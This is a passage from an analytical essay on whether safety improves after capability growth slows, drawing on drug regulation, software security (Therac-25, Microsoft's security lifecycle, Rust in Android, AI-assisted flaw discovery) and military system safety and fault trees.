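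Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate, and each time the deadline approached she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British journal about nerve damage in people who took the drug for a long time. She asked the company for more evidence, including that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, but she did not relent. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the German maker withdrew it.

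Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Several thousand of them were born in West Germany, where companies did not have to prove a drug safe before selling it. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States, and Ballentine credits the difference to the 1938 law, which required such proof. That seems right, although Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve the drug, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let it through.

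The 17 American cases also exposed a gap in the law. Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors to try on about 20,000 patients, and the company did not need the FDA's permission because the drug was officially experimental.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and drugs that did not work. His bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed a version of it that October. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to prove with well-controlled trials that it worked, and FDA had to actively approve it. Companies also had to notify FDA before testing a drug on people, obtain patients' consent in most cases and report side effects after approval. FDA received 1,066 notices of planned human tests in 1963.

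The best-known part of the 1962 law required manufacturers to show that a drug works. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

### How trials expose people in stages

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to about 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in perhaps 300 to 3,000 patients. AI developers do something similar when they release a model to a few users first.

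The number of patients in each phase limits how rare a harm it can reveal. Suppose a drug seriously harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. So if nobody in the trial is harmed, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

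| Stage | People taking the drug | Highest plausible rate if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 |
| Phase 2 | 100 to 300 | 1 in 33 to 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| After approval | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000, if doctors notice and report every case |

Imagine a drug that kills one patient in 20. If a company gave it to 3,000 people at once, about 150 would die. If the company starts with 60, about three will die, and there is a 95% chance of at least one death to warn the researchers before they go further. The elixir was far more dangerous than this. About 350 people took it and 105 died, so a trial with ten patients would have had a 97% chance of at least one death. (Animal tests would have been a much better way to find out.)

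Trials stop many dangerous drugs. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process of New Monoclonal Antibody Drug Conjugates* reports that drugs that fail before phase 2 mostly fail for safety reasons. Among those that fail in phases 2 and 3, 28% fail for safety reasons and 56% because they don't work well enough.

The rule holds only if the people in the trial face the same risk as later users. Thalidomide mainly harms embryos between about three and five weeks after conception. A company could test it on 20,000 men without seeing a single birth defect, and the rule would give a reassuring but useless limit of about 1 in 6,700. The Salk trial had the same weakness. Over 400,000 children received the vaccine safely, but Cutter's later batches were in effect a different product, and they paralysed about one person for every 1,000 children who received them.

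Common illnesses are also harder to detect as side effects than rare ones. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug doubles that to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each half of a trial to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. If the drug instead caused a rare illness in 1% of patients, at least one case would almost certainly appear among 300 patients, and doctors would probably recognise it.

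### Whether the 1962 law caused the slowdown

In 1973, two years before his study of car safety standards, Sam Peltzman published a study of the 1962 amendments. He again projected a trend from before the law, using the relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the drug market. This predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Companies introduced about 16, down from about 40 before the law. Peltzman also looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before the law and found few. He estimated that, on balance, the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

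Peltzman took his figures from de Haen, who counted about twice as many new drugs in the 1950s as the FDA did. De Haen's count falls by about 60% after 1962, while the FDA's falls by only a third. Both counts show a real decline, but the size of Peltzman's effect depends heavily on his choice of list.

The decline also started before the law. De Haen counted around 60 new drugs in 1959 and fewer than 30 in 1962. FDA's count fell from 23 in 1961 to 16 in 1962. The 1962 figure covers the year ending that June, more than three months before Congress passed the amendments. Companies may have held back some drugs because they expected a stricter law, but Kefauver's bill looked weak until July 1962, so this can't explain much of the drop.

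A second reply to Peltzman is that good ideas for new drugs were running out everywhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes roughly tripled it. Britain began safety reviews in 1964, so the comparison may somewhat understate the effect of regulation.

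Critics also argued that the missing drugs were not worth much. Alexander Schmidt, the head of FDA, told the Senate in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. FDA also reviewed the products it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had acted on 3,443 of them and found 1,051 ineffective. This suggests that Peltzman underestimated the waste, but it doesn't show that a third of the drugs in his count were useless, because FDA was counting products rather than new active ingredients, and many of the products were combinations of older drugs. But the pharmacologist William Wardell found 77 drugs introduced in 1962–71 that were available only in Britain and 21 that were available only in the United States. Some of the 77 were valuable.

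Approvals have also fallen sharply without a law like that of 1962. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites an average of 37.2 new drugs a year in 1995–99 and 22.6 in 2005–09. That 39% drop is larger than the one after 1962 in FDA's series. The paper suggests that policies favouring cheap generics over long patents may explain the decline. Part of the decline probably occurred because FDA's new reviewers had cleared a backlog in the 1990s.

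The 1962 law most likely reduced the number of new drugs for about a decade, and it probably made each one permanently more expensive to develop. Some of this came from protecting trial participants. Scannell notes that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive but would horrify people today. But the law can't be the main cause of the hundredfold fall in output per dollar. At the average rate of Eroom's law, output per dollar would have fallen by 60% between 1950 and 1962, before the law existed.

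Courts may have had a similar effect on vaccines. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but had to pay because it had broken an implicit promise that its vaccine was safe. According to Treanor, Offit argues convincingly that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry.

All this weakens any argument from the timing of the 1962 amendments that safety arrives once growth slows. If the strict new law caused part of the drop in new drugs, the two would coincide even if slower growth did nothing to encourage safety. The rest of the record doesn't have this problem, because the 1938 Act and the vaccine rules of 1955 both came well before the drop.

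### Harm after approval

Since trials miss rare side effects, regulators depend on reports from doctors and companies once a drug is on sale. Britain set up its "Yellow Card" scheme for doctors in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Doctors report only a small share of the harm they see. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that 94% of side effects typically go unreported. Reports can still reveal a strange new illness quite quickly, but they are poor at revealing an increase in a common one.

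Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, is the best-known example. About 20 million Americans took it. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug was protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The withdrawal came 42 years after the 1962 amendments, and Vioxx probably harmed far more Americans than the elixir did.

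Several studies have counted how often FDA or a company discovers a serious problem after approval:

| Drugs approved | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–85 | 198 | 52% had serious risks that emerged after approval |
| 1975–99 | 548 | 10% received FDA's strongest warning or left the market for safety reasons; 3% left the market |
| 2001–10 | 222 | 32% had a withdrawal, a new strongest warning or a safety announcement; 1% left the market |

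The first row comes from the US General Accounting Office in 1990, the second from Karen Lasser and colleagues in 2002, and the third from Nicholas Downing and colleagues in 2017. The percentages can't show a trend, because each study defined a problem differently and followed the drugs for a different length of time. Withdrawals are also hard to compare, because they depend on how strict the regulator is and whether patients have another treatment. Better monitoring also makes drugs look more dangerous, since it finds harm that earlier doctors would have missed.

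A true harm rate cannot be calculated. For early decades it is hard to find out how many people took a drug, and harder still to know how many it harmed, because sick people often get worse for reasons unrelated to their medicine. The acceptable risk also depends on the disease, so a drug that kills one patient in 100 may be acceptable for cancer but not for headaches. A harm rate also leaves out people who die waiting for a drug that regulators have delayed, the loss that worried Peltzman.

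The closest thing to a long data series comes from hospitals. In 1998 Jason Lazarou and colleagues combined 39 American studies from the 1960s to the 1990s and estimated that 0.32% of hospital patients died from reactions to drugs that doctors had given correctly. They found no clear change over about 30 years. The studies differed greatly in their methods, and many critics think the estimate is too high. Hospital patients were also getting older and sicker and taking more drugs, so each drug could have become safer without this rate falling. That makes it impossible to calculate a halfway year for medicines.

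## Software

The number of new drugs and the cost of inventing them give different dates for when medicine slowed down. Software has even more measures of capability, and only one, processor clock speed, clearly levelled off. Intel's processors went from 25 million cycles a second (25 MHz) in 1989 to 3,800 MHz in late 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. By then the chips were running too hot to go much faster. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6,200 MHz in short bursts, a rise of about 2.5% a year.

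Everything except clock speed kept growing. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead of making a single processor faster. The core of the Linux operating system grew from about 6 million lines of code at the end of 2003 to 40 million in early 2025. The internet connected about 60,000 computers in 1988, more than 100 million in 2001 and around a billion by the mid-2010s. People also gave software new jobs, from flying aircraft to delivering insulin. These changes matter more to most users than clock speed, so software as a whole has had no plateau. If the strong form of the claim were true, software would not have become much safer yet.

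Software safety means preventing harm in ordinary use, such as injury to a patient, while security means resisting deliberate attacks. Attackers choose their targets and change their methods, so the harm they do can rise even if the software stays the same. That makes security harder to measure than the safety of a boiler.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat shallow tumours with a weak electron beam. For deeper tumours it produced a beam about 100 times stronger and fired it at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received an enormous overdose. The older Therac-20 had independent hardware to prevent this. The company left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

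Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six people massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. In Texas in 1986, an operator typed the wrong kind of treatment and corrected it within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but one part of the program did not register it. Before the accidents, the company's engineers had assumed that testing had removed the programming errors, and they put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

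Much of the Therac-25's software came from the Therac-20, where the same errors had been harmless because the hardware stopped the beam. The engineers credited the software for the older machine's good record, which also depended on the hardware. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that code is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so years of safe use in one machine are little evidence that it will be safe in another.

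Thirty years after the accidents, she found little progress. Engineers still replaced hardware protection with software, and managers still trusted calculated probabilities more than experience. Similar radiation overdoses had continued. In her view, almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers mistakenly asked for. Most standards require checking whether a program meets its requirements, which can't catch that mistake.

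Leveson draws on three decades of investigating accidents and reading accident reports, but she gives no harm rate, so radiation therapy could have become much safer per treatment without contradicting her. Still, engineers in this case replaced a fairly safe machine with a more dangerous one, whereas in the usual story a crude machine slowly becomes safe. The new machine was more dangerous because they understood hardware failures much better than software errors, the same gap in knowledge that Leveson saw in steam boilers. This can happen each time software takes over a new job.

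### From the Morris worm to the Gates memo

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It made so many copies of itself that machines became unusable, though it destroyed no data. The usual estimate, which was little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such incidents.

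The centre could warn people and help them repair their systems, but it had no power over how companies wrote software. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* cites a news report that the worm infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo, reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that the company had won customers by adding features, but that features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". If employees had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wanted them to fix the problem. The Register was scornful because Gates's example of good practice was a change to Microsoft's email program that the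 company had made only after years of embarrassment.

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to the attacks. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) adds that Michael Howard, a security engineer, spent two hours that December explaining software flaws to Gates and gave him a book on the subject. Neither account mentions slowing growth. In the memo, Gates gives almost the opposite reason. He wanted security partly for the sake of further growth, because Microsoft was about to move its business onto internet services and he feared that people would not use them unless they were secure.

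Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features so its developers could look for flaws in the existing code. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) quotes Gates as saying that 8,500 engineers took part, the review lasted nearly two months instead of one, and the whole security effort had cost more than $100 million by July. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) reports that the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks. The security spending was less than 0.4% of Microsoft's revenue that year.

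### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt of two months could only clean up code that already existed. Microsoft turned the work into a permanent process, which Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe stage by stage:

| Stage | What Microsoft's staff do |
|---|---|
| Training | Engineers take a security course every year |
| Requirements | A central security team assigns an adviser, and the product team sets its security goals |
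| Design | The team lists every part of the program that outsiders can reach, turns off features that few people need, and models the threats |
| Writing code | Programmers follow rules for safer code, scan it with automatic tools, test it with faulty inputs and review each other's work |
| Testing | The whole team spends a period reviewing old and new code for security |
| Release | The central team reviews the product two to six months before completion |
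| After release | Staff fix reported flaws and work out why the earlier stages missed them |

Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most important part of the process. For each component, the team lists what needs protecting, how an outsider could reach it, what harm could follow and how likely that is, and then chooses a countermeasure. The method resembles a HAZOP, but it looks for attacks instead of faults such as a stuck valve. The staff put much less faith in hiring experts to try to break into a finished product. If those experts found many flaws, the earlier stages had failed and the team had to return to those stages.

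The first results looked very good. Microsoft issued 40 bulletins about critical or important flaws in Windows 2000 Server during its first 320 days on sale, and 9 for Windows Server 2003, the first version to go through most of the process, a drop of 78%. A later comparison, in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, shows a drop of 61%, from 62 bulletins to 24. Lipner and Howard still thought it too early to draw firm conclusions.

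Microsoft made the comparison itself. It had no "important" rating when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff later rated the old bulletins by the new rules, as Microsoft's reply to critics, *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), explains. One bulletin can also cover several flaws.

More fundamentally, people can only report the flaws they find. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) describes public reports as a sample that nobody controls, because they come from researchers with many different aims. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied fixes to three programs, including Mozilla's. For two of the three, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. Fewer reports can therefore mean fewer flaws or just fewer people working on them. For Windows, the bias probably ran against Microsoft, since the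 worms had drawn more attention to its products, so less scrutiny is unlikely to explain most of a 78% drop.

Reducing flaws in the newest product also did not protect people right away. In January 2003, a year after the memo, the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. A columnist in MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) expected the safer server versions to take several years to make up even half of those in use. Software companies can send a fix to every customer almost for free, but as with new cars, the benefit depends on owners replacing or updating what they have.

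### Whether code gets safer with age

Software provides an unusual test of part of the strong form. If people gradually find and fix a program's flaws, code that otherwise stays the same should become steadily safer. A plateau would then improve safety just by giving code time to age.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no good evidence that people find flaws at a slower rate as software ages. In three of the four operating systems he studied, the rate might have been constant for years. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for a decline in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, ordinary software was unlikely to.

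OpenBSD's developers keep a public record of every change. Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched older versions of the code to find when each first appeared. This let them separate flaws already in the 1998 version from those introduced by later changes.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws, and a statistical model suggested that about a third were still hidden after seven and a half years. Nobody recorded how hard people had searched, so a loss of interest in the old code could explain some of the decline in reports.

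In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They found that OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure over time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. The improvement seems to come largely from repairing old code.

So code does improve with age, as the argument from plateaus requires, but the product can keep growing while this happens. OpenBSD's developers added or altered about 11 million lines during the original study (some only by renaming files), and at least 61% of the final version was unchanged code from 1998.

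### Memory safety

Since most flaws are in new code, a company could do better by preventing them there. The most important kind to prevent is the memory-safety error. In the older languages C and C++, a programmer can mistakenly write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory after the program has released it for other uses. The language doesn't prevent these mistakes, and an attacker may be able to exploit them to take control of the machine. The Morris worm spread partly through a flaw of this kind.

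Many languages prevent these errors, and some are decades old. Java, released in 1995, checks the program as it runs and cleans up unused memory automatically. But this takes time and memory that programmers who write operating systems often can't spare. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast the data. It also rejects programs in which one part could change data while another is reading it. If a running program tries to reach past the end of a list, it stops instead of corrupting memory.

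Programmers can turn off some of these protections in marked "unsafe" blocks, which operating systems need for tasks such as controlling hardware. About 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, is in such blocks.

Google began favouring memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019 and mostly left the old code alone. Google (2024) explains that this can work quickly because, once a company stops adding new flaws, the old ones dwindle as they are fixed. If flaws last 2.5 years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). After five years that is e⁻², or about 14%, so new code has roughly 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

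Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019, which was 76% of all its reported security flaws (The Hacker News, 2025). Google expected 36 for all of 2024, or 24% of the total. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. The usual share in the industry is about 70%.

Part of the fall in the memory-safety share came from an increase in other flaws. The percentages imply about 293 flaws of all kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2024, so flaws unrelated to memory rose from about 70 to 114 while the total roughly halved. Memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others, so the risk probably fell by more than the total did. But Google counted flaws, and nobody knows how much the number of successful attacks changed.

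Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found only one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and it was caught before release. With only one case to go on, the true rate for Rust could easily be five times higher, but that would still be about 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

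Rust did not slow Google's programmers down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Programmers who choose Rust may be more skilled or have easier tasks, though Vander Stoep notes that many of Google's engineers write in both languages.

The Android figures are the best evidence in software against the strong form of the claim. The formula above implies that if Google had stopped changing Android in 2019, except for repairs, the number of flaws would have fallen from 223 a year to about 30 by 2024. Android kept growing, yet Google had counted only 27 flaws by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. The comparison is rough, because Google was also improving its older code in other ways. But it suggests that Google got nearly all the safety benefit of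 a plateau by slowing the growth of unsafe code alone.

This improvement and most of Microsoft's still came after the plateau of 2004 if capability is measured by clock speed, but it's hard to see how slower growth in clock speed would have caused either. The weak form fits much better, because Microsoft reorganised its work 13 years after the Morris worm and Google turned to safer languages 31 years after it.

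### AI and the supply of flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

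Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

The security researcher Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Anthropic said the number was low because many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, it had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, were overloaded. The last point seems right, because companies repairing their own code moved much faster, using a publicly available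 Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Other counts confirm that people are finding many more flaws, whichever model is best. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that the number discovered in popular products was on pace to double within a year. In November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a social media estimate that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. Many of these flaws already existed, so the rise doesn't show that software has become less secure. This is the same counting problem as in 2003, but with a huge increase in search effort.

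AI also writes code, and the published tests of that code are discouraging but old. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, write programs for 89 situations in which security mistakes are easy to make. About 40% of the programs had a flaw. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models and found flaws in 45% of the results. Neither test shows how often human programmers would fail at the same tasks, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The total number of flaws also depends on how much code is written. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but tripled the amount of new code, programmers would still add 50% more flaws.

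### Who has gained so far

A researcher at the security company VulnCheck says AI has helped defenders find flaws more than it has helped attackers use them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's finding that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. This offers limited reassurance, because VulnCheck found a similar proportion for all flaws disclosed in 2025, and attackers have never needed more than a small fraction of them.

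Google's security researchers are less optimistic. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and attack. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, a Russian report on the same study, says that attackers are taking less time to exploit a flaw once a patch is out. Users who install updates slowly are therefore in more danger than before, even when the software company has released a fix.

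The security company Rapid7 found that disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws had risen by up to 40%, according to Cyber Daily. The proportion that attackers exploit has therefore probably fallen. But the harm comes from attacks, and by that measure people were somewhat worse off. Rapid7's figures can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

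Software companies can keep up with growth when their safety work grows along with the code. A Rust compiler checks the millionth line as thoroughly as the first. Repairing flaws by hand doesn't scale this way, because the number of maintainers doesn't rise when an AI model finds ten times as many problems. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write patches, which is about the clearest case in software for slower growth. Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, so one company slowing down may not give maintainers much time.

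## Aircraft and missiles

Early aviators could not rely on fixing problems after seeing a failure, as software companies can, because the first failure might kill them. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made many successful glider flights, lost control of a glider in 1896, fell and broke his neck.

Otto Lilienthal's death in a glider crash prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up the problem of flight. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how they put control first and spent years on gliders before adding an engine. Wilbur reasoned that if the motor of a controllable machine failed, the pilot could descend slowly and land. The brothers sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites, and when they rode in them they stayed low over soft sand. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, put power first. His engine was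 about four times as powerful as the Wrights', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River in December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

The comparison with Langley is imperfect because his aircraft seems to have broken or caught on its catapult during the launch, so poor control may not have caused that failure. Steering makes an aeroplane useful as well as safe, so the Wrights gave up little capability by working on it first. Still, they are an exception to the weak form of the claim, because they worked on safety before the technology existed. Early flying remained very dangerous. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died.

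### Fly, crash, fix

For decades after the Wrights, engineers made aircraft safer mainly by a method they later called "fly-fix-fly". According to *History of System Safety* (Braman, 2018), they designed an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until it crashed, fixed the fault and flew again.

Learning from crashes works only if people can bear the loss, investigators can find out what went wrong, and enough similar aircraft are flying to benefit from the fix. In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months. The Royal Navy recovered much of the first from the sea off Elba, but the second fell into water too deep to search. Engineers then put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore. They concluded that repeated flights had cracked the cabin around its openings. The manufacturer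 redesigned the Comet, and other companies used the findings in their own jets.

In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) thinks fly-fix-fly suits airliners because their designs change slowly, so a lesson from one crash usually applies to the next model. She says accident rates rose and pilots made different kinds of mistakes when manufacturers introduced new technology, such as computerised controls and cockpit screens.

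Slow technical change doesn't help if known faults go unrepaired. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. Regulators left the repair to a voluntary agreement, and nobody made sure it was done on every aircraft. Two years later a door failed in the same way near Paris, and 346 people died.

The US Air Force tolerated far larger losses. Between 1952 and 1966 it lost 7,715 aircraft, more than 500 a year, in accidents that killed 8,547 people. According to Leveson, investigators blamed most of these accidents on pilots, though many flight engineers thought the designs were also at fault.

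### Why missiles needed another method

Engineers had already made this complaint in 1946. In January, Amos Wood proposed that aircraft makers consider safety throughout design, and in September William Stieglitz argued that a manufacturer needed a safety group just as it needed an aerodynamics group. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes his view that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes". He also saw that this would be hard to argue for, because if an accident doesn't happen, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

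Ballistic missiles made the argument much stronger. One accident with a nuclear warhead could kill more people than all those Air Force crashes. Engineers could test only a few missiles, an explosion left little to examine, and accidents couldn't be blamed on pilot error.

On the first long-range missiles, Atlas and Titan, each designer was responsible for the safety of his own part. Leveson explains that many problems where the parts met went unnoticed. She quotes an Air Force manual on a silo lift whose designers had thought only about raising a fuelled missile for launch. During a test, the crew had to lower one to remove its fuel. The lift held until the last five feet, then dropped the missile, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100. In another accident, a single fault in a hydraulic system let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people. Launches failed because workers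 had fitted gyroscopes or electrical plugs backwards.

The Air Force opened a system safety office for missiles in July 1960. System safety means finding and removing the hazards of a whole system during design, including those that arise when parts that each work properly interact. The Air Force issued its first system safety specification in April 1962 and that autumn made system safety a contract requirement for Minuteman, its new missile.

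Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The first specification came before the Atlas F squadrons became operational in late 1962, so earlier accidents and launch failures must have prompted it, although people often credit the Atlas F explosions. Those explosions did help end the missile's service, because repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the fleet and sped up Minuteman instead.

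The new discipline therefore appeared while capability was growing fast. The German V-2 of 1944 could fly about 200 miles, and by 1959 the Atlas could fly more than 5,000, an increase of about 24% a year. The top speed of aircraft rose from roughly 600 mph in 1946 to 1,600 mph in 1961.

Adoption was also quick. The Defense Department required system safety programmes on its development contracts from 1966 and published a common standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. NASA had concentrated on ordinary workplace safety until a fire in 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad. It then built a programme based largely on the military's. The 16-year gap between the 1946 proposals and the 1962 specification is consistent with the weak form of the claim, but it is short compared with the gaps for boilers and cars.

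### The procedure

The current edition of the standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) amended it, and an Air Force supplement from May 2026 still applies it.

Engineers first list the hazards of the whole system, including its software, its users and the places where parts connect. They use accident records from similar systems, but they have to look for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone as well. They then rate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, and combine the ratings:

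| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. "Catastrophic" covers any accident that could kill someone, disable someone permanently and totally, do serious irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. The table is crude for the worst accidents because it puts one worker's death in the same column as the accidental detonation of a warhead. A department that builds nuclear weapons therefore needs further rules for them.

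Next, engineers look for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. They should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and finally rely on signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. For the silo lift, the best solution would be a missile that never needs to unload its fuel. If that were impossible, the designers could make the lift strong enough to lower a fuelled missile, add an automatic brake, fit an alarm for excess weight or, as a last resort, tell crews never to lower a missile with fuel aboard.

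After checking that the changes work, the engineers record the remaining risk, and an official must formally accept it before anyone is exposed to it. The team updates the list of hazards for as long as the system is in use. The second edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), introduced both the duty to accept risk and the ratings of likelihood. Under that duty, a named person has to decide that a risk is worth taking, whereas before it might have stayed in an engineer's notes.

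Engineers need a different table for software because they can't use the record of older programs to estimate how often a new one will fail. Instead, they rate how much control the software has over dangerous equipment and whether a person or an independent device would have time to step in, and they check programs that act alone most thoroughly.

### A fault tree

Missile engineers also needed a way to study accidents that had never happened. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns developed the fault tree at Bell Labs around 1961 for Minuteman's launch control system, and Boeing later used it on the whole missile. Unlike a HAZOP, a fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes.

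The analyst joins the causes with two main kinds of gate. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the event above an OR gate happens if any event below it does, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it do.

Suppose the accident is a rocket motor igniting while technicians are in the silo. For this to happen, current must reach the igniter and the safety switch must fail to block it, so an AND gate joins these two events. Each event has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one missile in one year.

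| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A short circuit sends current | 0.0010 |
| Stray radio energy sends current | 0.0005 |
| **Current reaches the igniter (either of these)** | **0.0015** |
| The safety switch breaks | 0.0002 |
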